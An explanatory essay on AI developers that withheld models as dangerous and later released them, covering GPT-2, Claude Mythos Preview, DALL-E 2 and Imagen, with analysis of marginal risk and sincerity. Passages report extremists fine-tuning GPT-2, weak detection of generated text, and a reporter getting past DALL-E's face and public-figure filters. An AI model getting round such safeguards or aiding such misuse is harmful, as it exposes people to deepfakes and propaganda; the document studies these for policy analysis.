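# When AI developers release what they had withheld as dangerous: what the reversal shows about the original claim

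## What a later release can and cannot show about an earlier warning

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld a model named Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for the public. Two months later, it put a version with added guardrails on general sale. Anthropic had said the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Scientific American reported in *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

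In 2019, OpenAI held back most of a text generator called GPT-2 as dangerous, then published it in stages by November. Similar episodes have since involved image generators, voice cloning and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Each begins with a hazard claim, a developer's public statement that releasing something would enable serious harm. A reversal follows when the developer releases all or part of what it had used the claim to withhold. Critics tend to take the reversal as proof that the claim was a pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. Defenders reply that circumstances had changed.

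The dispute matters because other people act on these warnings. After the Mythos announcement, German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing for AI risk had intensified. Outsiders usually cannot check a developer's claims, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that relying on such claims encourages either blind trust or blind rejection. A reversal makes people more likely to reject them, sometimes with good reason.

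### What a developer can hold back

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running training code on training data. The developer can withhold any of the three. In its 2019 announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI said it would not release the dataset, the training code or the GPT-2 weights, and it published only a much smaller version of the model.

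Developers also choose who may use the finished model, and how. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's site or app. An API lets them send requests from their own programs, but the model stays on the developer's servers. A developer can also sell a model without one of its features, or show users the answers but hide the reasoning.

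These forms differ most in whether the developer can change its mind.

| What the developer withholds | What a release hands over | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy that anyone can run, alter and strip of its safeguards | No |
| Training code | Part of the recipe for a similar model | No, once people have copied it |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | No, once people have copied it |
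| A feature | One more ability in a model the developer still hosts | Yes, for future use |
| API access | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Yes, for one customer or for all |
| Written reasoning | The working text behind each answer | The display, yes; text that users have saved, no |

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model can reduce, restrict or block access when someone misuses it, whereas a release of weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete the weights, which stops many casual users, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that anyone determined can still find a copy elsewhere.

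A company that withholds weights for fear of misuse and later sells API access has reversed its decision only slightly, if at all, because it still withholds the weights. A sincere developer should also need less reassurance before opening an API than before publishing weights, because it can undo the first but not the second.

Publishing a model does not make it usable by everyone. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, takes at least eight specialised processors even in a compressed form. These cost about $200,000, not including the servers. By contrast, people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, can use a closed model if it has a simple chat window.

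### Sincere, true, useful

In most arguments about reversals, people mix up three questions: whether the developer believed its hazard claim, whether the claim was true, and whether withholding did any good.

Whether a warning was sincere, whether it was true, and whether withholding the system helped are questions that need different evidence. Sincerity can be judged from the company's conduct and its records of how it decided. Judging whether the warning was true calls for tests by outsiders or a history of misuse. Whether withholding helped depends largely on what other people did, including whether a rival built the same thing within weeks and whether defenders used the delay to repair what was vulnerable.

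The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, does not separate the three. He observes that the world has not ended, that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the warning, and that the company then released the model anyway, a routine he sums up as "Scare, hype, release." The first observation concerns truth, but it is weak evidence, because only selected organisations had the model for those two months and the public then got it with guardrails, so nobody tested what would happen if the public had it without them. The valuation concerns sincerity, but investors would also pay more for a company whose alarming model was as capable as it said. Marcus's point about repetition is stronger. Some of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement went on to Anthropic, which fits a practised publicity routine but also fits a group of people who have held the same worry for seven years.

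Developers can sincerely believe a false claim about their own models, since they can overrate them and they judge them before the public has tried them. OpenAI also hedged its 2019 decision heavily, calling it an experiment and writing that it was not sure the decision was right. A later change of course contradicts a hedged claim less than a confident one. Some observers thought the caution was useful although the danger was small. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people in AI policy largely welcomed OpenAI's restraint as a start on norms for publishing risky research, "even if this particular work was not especially risky." The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, doubted that staging the release had helped, since others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent. She was answering the third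 question, so her answer is not evidence of whether OpenAI meant what it said.

A claim can also be both true and convenient. In the same article, the developer Simon Willison called "too dangerous to release" a great way to build buzz, but added that he expected the caution was warranted for Mythos. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity." If he is right, nearly every warning is convenient for whoever gives it, so convenience alone doesn't show whether a warning is honest or accurate. A company may both fear misuse and enjoy the publicity, and calling its warning a pretext is fair only if the fear made no difference to what it did.

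### Why an honest developer watches its rivals

Suppose a developer withholds a model that finds software flaws, and a competitor then releases an equally good one for free. Withholding the first model still costs its developer money and deprives legitimate users of it, but no longer protects much, because attackers can use the competitor's.

What has changed is the marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define it as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline, which may be an unaided human, the technology of some past year, the company's own previous model or a rival's current one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers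 choose inconsistently among these.

Rivals' models already figure in company policy. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, openly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The clearest rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it first rigorously confirms the facts and then meets three conditions:

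- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change in public;
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back that up.

The same document has a second baseline. OpenAI decides whether a model counts as highly capable in biology by comparing the help it gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release does not change that baseline. OpenAI could therefore relax the safeguards around a model and still class it as hazardous without contradicting itself.

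Anthropic reasoned similarly in the 2025 version of its policy, writing that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Under the policy's third version, the company assesses both overall and marginal risk in regular reports, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

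Still, "a rival did it first" is not always a good argument. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk stays level only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, also increase with the number of users. The developer has to judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside, under commercial pressure to find them inadequate. Even a correct comparison on the day of release does not show what will happen once people modify the model, a point that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes about downloadable weights.

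The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* makes a more basic objection, that once institutions adopt the concept of marginal risk, it justifies taking risks nobody should take. The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contains a milder form of the worry, that each model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This is a serious criticism of the policy, but it doesn't show that the original warning was insincere. A developer who reasons this way may have believed the warning, may still believe it, and will release the model anyway. Measurements that could settle the matter are also scarce. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse attributed to open models and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk in most of them.

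### Weighing a reversal as evidence

How far, then, should a reversal shift anyone's opinion of the developer's honesty? The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests. It measures how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here the explanations are that the hazard claim was a pretext and that it was sincere:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{pretext})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{sincere})}$$

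After the release, the odds that the warning was a pretext should equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The two examples below use illustrative numbers, not estimates from data, and both start from even odds, a 50% belief that the warning was a pretext.

In **example (a)**, the developer releases after rivals catch up. A sincere developer who thinks in terms of marginal risk will probably release at this point, though some would hold out (assumed probability 0.8). A developer who used safety as a pretext will almost certainly release, since secrecy no longer gives it an advantage (assumed probability 0.95). The ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.19, which raises belief in pretext from 50% to about 54%.

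In **example (b)**, the developer releases what it withheld at a product launch, with no rival, new safeguard or new evidence. A sincere developer would seldom do this, so the probability is 0.1. If the warning was a pretext, the release is an ordinary business decision, with a probability of 0.6. The release is therefore six times as likely under pretext as under sincerity, which raises belief in pretext from 50% to about 86%.

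In both examples, the developer warned and then released what it had withheld. The reversal alone barely changes the first estimate, and most of the evidence comes from what accompanied it.

The result also depends on the reader's starting belief. A reader who initially gave pretext only a 20% chance would end at about 23% in the first example and 60% in the second. Of the other inputs, the 0.1 is the easiest to dispute. Outsiders see only that the developer published no new evidence, but it may have run private tests that reassured it. If that happens often enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio drops to 2, and a reader who started at 50% ends at 67%. This is a good reason for developers to publish such tests and for critics to ask for them before drawing conclusions.

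*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for signals that are difficult or impossible to send unless they are true. A statement of concern is easy to make whether or not it is sincere, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Forgoing sales for a year while competitors sell the same thing is much harder to fake, and it remains some evidence of sincerity even if the developer later releases the product. OpenAI has promised since April 2025 to acknowledge any lowering of its safeguards, so if it loosens them quietly and only afterwards attributes the change to a rival, that should count against it.

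The calculation answers only the question about sincerity. Even if we are 86% confident that the warning was a pretext, the hazard could have been entirely real, because a company can cite a real danger without caring about it.

### Which cases, and which are missing

In each case from GPT-2 to Claude Fable 5, the model Anthropic released in June 2026, a developer publicly gave a safety reason for withholding something specific, then later released some or all of it or changed the reason. Each case also has enough dated statements to compare the original decision with the later change.

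They are also the famous cases, and famous reversals are a biased sample. Developers had been withholding voice-cloning systems on safety grounds since 2023, yet Scientific American wrote in April 2026 that no major developer since OpenAI in 2019 had deemed a system too dangerous for the public. Less publicized decisions are even easier to overlook. In 2019 an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. CSET recounts that he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and kept his copy private. The same year Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. That decision gets one line in the timeline of OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

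Warnings that a developer stood by make no further news, and a list of reversals leaves them out even though they would be evidence of sincerity. It also leaves out models that companies never announced, which outsiders cannot count. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading firms have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. The share of well-known warnings that were pretexts is therefore a poor starting estimate of how likely the next warning is to be one.

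## GPT-2, 2019: a text generator released in four steps

GPT-2 continued a piece of text by predicting a likely next word, adding it, and repeating the process for as long as the user wanted. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages that it found through links popular with Reddit users. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Vincent (2019) reported in The Verge that OpenAI and outside experts agreed it was a brilliant execution of known techniques rather than a breakthrough. OpenAI estimated that about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

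### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines said

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. All of these already existed, but OpenAI worried that text generators would make them cheaper.

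OpenAI did not call GPT-2 dangerous anywhere in the post. That word came from the newspapers. A day later, Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, and The Verge still did so in November in its headline, *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous*.

OpenAI had claimed less than the headlines suggested. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's representatives later said they did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but were not completely sure it wasn't, and that they were more concerned about text generators in general. Miles Brundage, then a research scientist at OpenAI, told Vincent that the company had tried to describe both GPT-2's abilities and the risks of a broader class of systems, and "should have been more precise on that distinction." The February post did make it hard to tell whether OpenAI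 was withholding GPT-2 because of what GPT-2 itself could do.

OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, not to release the model. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it could hope only to limit how many groups had such a model at first and to give the field time to talk. The digital-rights group EFF objected to the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher keeps a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and then publishes. EFF argued that no manufacturer could fix the public's readiness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

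### The embargoed briefing

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, so a wave of articles appeared on the same day. EFF reported that a few journalists had access to the full model before the announcement. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researcher who had, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many academics in the field thought the work was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except media hype.

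Embargoes are routine, as The Next Web acknowledged, and don't reveal a motive. The choice of audience is more awkward for OpenAI, because a lab that fears convincing machine-written propaganda would do well to let specialists in text generation and disinformation examine the model first. Brundage said the lab had consulted outside experts about the risks, but it published a bulleted list rather than an assessment others could check. Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the model was dangerous. He also thought the company had primed reporters with its own narrative. Brundage replied that OpenAI had told the journalists the model sometimes broke down, and had hoped they would notice this for themselves. He conceded that they had done so less than he and his colleagues had expected.

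### From partial release to staged release

EFF was right that OpenAI had announced no plan for a full release. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI labs control access to their research, observes that the policy looked at first like "partial release". OpenAI first called it "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model | OpenAI's stated plan for the rest |
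|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text | Discuss the strategy again in six months |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and part of the training data | Release larger models gradually, and share them privately with partners meanwhile |
| August | 774 million | A report and a template for model-sharing agreements | Release the full model in a few months, unless misuse or a partner's findings changed this |
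| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's output | Nothing left to release but data |

(OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May, OpenAI changed its reasoning as well as the name. It argued that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many others could already train something similar. OpenAI made this argument from marginal risk three months after the original warning and before anyone had published a full-sized copy.

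By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", although the plan dated from May. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, likewise presents the small February release as meant to allow time for testing and preparation. This describes OpenAI's hopes fairly, but it makes the eventual release sound settled from the start.

The history was still in dispute in 2025. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it no longer expected general AI to arrive in one discontinuous moment. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, by then OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused it of "rewriting history" about the launch of GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI's posts described only an experiment and an intention to reconsider. From May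 onwards, they described a gradual process in which the company would learn from each release before making the next.

### The evidence OpenAI gathered

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI spent the nine months. OpenAI made agreements with research groups at four institutions to study the models, ran its own experiments on detecting generated text, and monitored for misuse. The partners were not wholly independent, because the standard agreement required them to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

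Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, a person picked the most readable stories from a batch, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The second study had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a score out of 10.

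The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories did better. Everyone in this study read generated text, so the scores compare the models with one another but not with a newspaper. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they suspected a machine had written the text.

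In the August post releasing the 774-million model, OpenAI wrote that the 72% result, along with similar research by others, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it wrote that the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. But that rise was measured from the model it had released three months earlier. Measured from the 355-million model, the gain is 0.84 points, of which the August release had already accounted for 0.65. Staged release makes this kind of argument easy to make, because each stage becomes the baseline for the next.

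A terrorism research team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. The team collected writing by white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the model on each collection. They then had each copy continue the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The copies picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and software that sorted their outputs by topic separated them largely by ideology. The imitation had lapses, such as when the white-supremacist copy argued for several lines that the left should destroy Christianity. The experiment showed that a group with some technical skill could produce propaganda in bulk, but the team did not test whether it would persuade anyone.

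Detection, the obvious countermeasure, fell short of OpenAI's own standard. In August the company estimated that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. The one it released in November recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 generated posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. Fine-tuning makes detection harder. When the Middlebury team ran another lab's detector on text from its copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on extremist material, the detector missed most of the generated text, though it almost never flagged human writing. OpenAI also admitted that publishing its detector would help people evade it.

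Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Most of those involved showed little technical understanding, and the researchers believed that press coverage of the February announcement had attracted them. If so, the warning alerted some of the people OpenAI was worried about to the tool. The researchers acknowledged that they could not observe states or sophisticated criminals this way. They were more confident about less skilled groups, concluding that the threat was "not as immediate as we previously thought."

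Between February and November, OpenAI lowered its estimate of the danger from amateurs and published its reason. It still had no safeguard that would make the full model safe to release, and two of its partner studies suggested that the model could do roughly what OpenAI had feared.

### Rivals and replicas

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though a replica could be much worse than the original. Connor Leahy, the student who trained a copy and then kept it private, published measurements in *Addendum*. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47, although he had used at least as much hardware. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. Withholding it therefore protected very little, and one reason he gave for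 withholding it was that a release would undermine his message about caution.

A more successful copy came from Brown University. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 2019, using about $50,000 of computing time that Google provided. The model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of their tests, and they published the weights in August. They argued that anyone with the money could do the same, and that large models were the best available way to recognise generated text. Vanya Cohen, one of the students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. By then NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion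 parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's.

For more than two months, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the model that OpenAI was still withholding. In November the company acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. This is a rather weak reason for withholding a model, since by autumn the delay can have protected hardly anyone. But the delay also suggests that OpenAI was not waiting for a rival to give it an excuse, since it had one in August and still withheld the full model.

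Some developers followed OpenAI's example. According to Lawfare, the researchers who built Grover, a similar generator, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially held back their large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter version of its generator on the grounds that it was no bigger than the models OpenAI and the Grover team had already published. OpenAI had justified its own May release by pointing to what others could train. Critics of marginal risk warn about this circularity, in which developers justify their releases by pointing to one another.

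### Whether money explains the decision

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft agreed the same year to invest $1 billion. Reporters called OpenAI a nonprofit in February, and by August MIT Technology Review was calling it a for-profit. But OpenAI then gave away GPT-2's weights and launched no GPT-2 product, which counts against the natural suspicion that it had withheld the model in order to sell it. It began selling access to a text generator only in 2020, with the much larger GPT-3.

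The free release is much weaker evidence against the charge of a publicity stunt. The headlines had appeared by 15 February, and after that OpenAI could publish the weights without losing any of the attention. The February post also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. There is better evidence of sincerity from 2018, before OpenAI had GPT-2 to promote. Shevlane recounts that OpenAI staff helped write a report that year on malicious uses of AI, and the company predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. OpenAI therefore did not invent the worry to promote GPT-2. It may still have welcomed or planned for the coverage, and nothing it did afterwards settles whether it did.

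OpenAI has still not released WebText, the full dataset on which it trained GPT-2. It published a list of the 1,000 most common source sites and a sample of roughly 260,000 documents, about 3% of the total. The Brown students had to rebuild the collection from Reddit links and could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's. In February OpenAI had given the same safety reason for withholding the data as for the weights. That reason no longer made much sense once anyone could download the finished model, because a spammer does not need the training data. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as copyright in the web pages, but it gave none in its November post. Critics of the publicity paid little attention to the withheld data, although it is the one part of the decision that the original reason clearly no longer explains.

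### What the absence of misuse shows

A common verdict is that OpenAI's warning was false because the harm it warned of never came. There are good reasons to accept this verdict for GPT-2 itself. Rao pointed out that bad prose had never held fake news back, since its makers often copy from other stories, and that spam filters check the sender's address and recent activity as well as the wording. The Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) quotes Yochai Benkler, a Harvard professor, who argued that the most damaging false stories come from political extremists and trolls who exploit deep-seated hatred. He did not expect the ability to generate false text at scale to affect most disinformation. If they are right, GPT-2 made it easier to produce text that was already plentiful.

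In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weaker evidence that GPT-2 was harmless than it seems. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller models. OpenAI was also watching open forums for text that it had itself shown to be hard to recognise. A harmful model could have produced the same result if the people misusing it kept quiet.

OpenAI's defenders can also reply that the warning was mainly about what came next. In November the company wrote that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent. Looking back on the decision five years later, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, compared such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).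 In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues more broadly that when a technology is improving exponentially, people who wait for visible harm before taking precautions will always take them too late.

Influence campaigns or spam written with later models would support this forecast only if the generated text did something that hired writers and copied articles could not. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) noted that fake text has to be produced on a large scale to matter, because a person could write a single false article unaided. Even strong evidence of such an effect would show only that the warning about the technology was right, not whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model was dangerous in 2019.

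If the danger lay in later models, the best explanation for withholding this one is that OpenAI wanted practice. Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, defended the decision on these grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected someone to publish an equivalent within months, as happened, but thought the field should work out its rules on a case where little was at stake. Clark similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. In its February post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would serve as a case study, so critics can't fairly say this motive was hidden, though they can fairly complain that the decision came across to the public as a response to an emergency.

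OpenAI could not have delayed access to a model like GPT-2 for long. The Brown students' copy cost about $50,000 in 2019, and Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. OpenAI's nine-month delay produced a detector that it considered too inaccurate to use alone, some early measurements of how readily people believe generated news, and a release procedure that some researchers were still recommending in 2023, when Solaiman reviewed the options.

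## Image generators, 2022 to 2026: restrictions loosened after an open rival appeared

By 2022 several companies had built programs that turn a written description into a convincing picture within seconds. OpenAI previewed one, DALL-E 2, in April, and Google described another, Imagen, in May. Both companies at first withheld public access for safety reasons, then later allowed it. Their warnings are easier to test than the warning about GPT-2, because a comparable model soon became free to download and people have since done much of what the companies feared.

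### What OpenAI and Google said

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card called targeted harassment, bullying and exploitation a "principal area of concern", the Washington Post reported in *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022). About 25 outside researchers, whom OpenAI had recruited to look for flaws, recommended removing realistic faces from both uploads and generated images. OpenAI declined, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, said the company could not work out how to offer the feature safely without including it. OpenAI told its testers not to post realistic faces on social media, so the original restriction covered only sharing such faces.

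OpenAI did accept the researchers' advice to begin with trusted users. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people had access at first, including OpenAI staff and board members, and only for non-commercial purposes. OpenAI also kept the model's weights private. It had similarly published only a smaller version of its previous image generator, described in *GLIDE* (2021), trained on filtered images.

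By May OpenAI was giving a different reason for the rule on faces. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) tied the rule to biases that DALL-E 2 had picked up from its training data, and did not mention deepfakes. It also reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags. Users had made 3 million images by then, so even if they had downloaded every one, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. These users had been invited and knew that OpenAI was watching, so the figures are a poor guide to what the public would do.

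Google withheld more. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) introduced its image generator, Imagen, without releasing code or a public demonstration, citing harassment, misinformation and bias. The paper also raised concerns about the training data. About 400 million of the roughly 860 million captioned images came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The paper concluded that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time."

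One limitation Google listed, that Imagen was worse at drawing people than other subjects, had more to do with quality than with danger. Raters asked to pick the more realistic of an Imagen picture and a real photograph chose Imagen 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% once pictures of people were left out. This weakness is a reason to hold back a product whether or not it can hurt anyone. Google stated it openly, so it can't count as a concealed motive.

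### The order of events

| Date | Step | Reason given | New safeguard described |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 to invited users | Learn about risks on a small scale | Filtered training data, blocked prompts, no sharing of realistic faces |
| May 2022 | Google describes Imagen but withholds it | Misuse, bias, unvetted data | None |
| June 2022 | OpenAI lets users share realistic faces | New protections against deception | Blocks on face uploads and on likenesses of all public figures |
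| 12 July 2022 | Midjourney, a start-up, opens its generator to the public | | |
| 20 July 2022 | OpenAI starts inviting 1 million people to a paid version | Lessons from the preview | More accurate filters, more varied pictures of people |
| 22 August 2022 | Stability AI, another start-up, publishes Stable Diffusion's weights | Users deserve trust | An image filter that users can switch off |
| 19 September 2022 | OpenAI lets users upload and edit faces | An improved safety system | Stronger filters, new ways to detect misuse |
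| 28 September 2022 | OpenAI drops the waitlist | Safety lessons from real use | The same filters and detection |
| 2 November 2022 | Google announces two small public demos of Imagen | Collect early feedback | Users can request only cities and monsters |
| Early 2024 | Google puts Imagen 2 in its Bard chatbot | Safety work on the new model | A filter for named people, an invisible watermark |

OpenAI first loosened some of its rules before either rival had opened to the public, and it tightened others at the same time. Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* quotes the June email to testers, which allowed them to share invented faces but stopped them from uploading real ones. The filter on famous names, which had covered only politicians, now covered celebrities too. OpenAI lifted the ban on uploading real faces in September, about three months after imposing it.

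OpenAI released the paid version of DALL·E eight days after Midjourney opened. It had probably been preparing for longer, since the release involved prices, commercial rights and a million invitations. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI still said it was rejecting uploads of realistic faces to prevent deceptive images.

The September changes look more like a response to competition. Stability AI had released a free model that could edit faces, and its head, Emad Mostaque, had mocked OpenAI's "paternalistic approach of not trusting users." Four weeks later OpenAI allowed face edits. It told users that its safety system had improved enough to minimise the harm from deepfakes, according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces*, and it required the consent of anyone in an uploaded photo. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) gave a similar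 explanation nine days later. OpenAI did not mention a rival in either message or include test results that would let an outsider check the improvement.

Limited outside testing found gaps in the new filters. A Washington Post reporter uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and generated an image of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House, all of which OpenAI's rules prohibited.

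OpenAI could have made the better argument that blocking face edits protected few people once anyone could make them with Stable Diffusion. Instead, it relied on safeguards that only it could inspect. Miles Brundage, by then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw "that others were catching up." The September explanation was therefore probably incomplete. That doesn't mean OpenAI had invented the worry about faces, because it kept paying for filters and reviewers, and kept the weights private, while a competitor gave away a similar model with almost no restrictions.

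Google was slower. The first public version of Imagen, previewed in 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022), let app users in six countries design an imaginary city or make a monster dance, neither of which would help anyone harass another person. In January 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. For some products the company would try to curb toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them, according to the reprint in Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Outsiders seldom see such direct evidence that a rival changed a company's safety standard. But the presentation covered Google's AI products in general, so it doesn't establish why Google released Imagen.

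Google had real safeguards in place by the time of the wider release. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, August 2023) introduced a watermark hidden in the pixels of Imagen's pictures, at first for a limited number of business customers. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* also described a filter against images of named people, adversarial testing, and safety work on the training data. These safeguards address the worry about deception fairly well. But the Imagen 2 announcement gave no measurements of bias, which had been one of Google's main reasons for withholding the first Imagen.

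### Public figures, 2025

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) described three ways the company's next image model blocked pictures of public figures: refusing requests, using a list of forbidden names, and checking the finished picture. In March 2025, OpenAI dropped the general block for its new image generator, part of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users could now depict adult public figures unless they had opted out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) described the new generator as significantly more capable than the DALL-E series, able to produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones.

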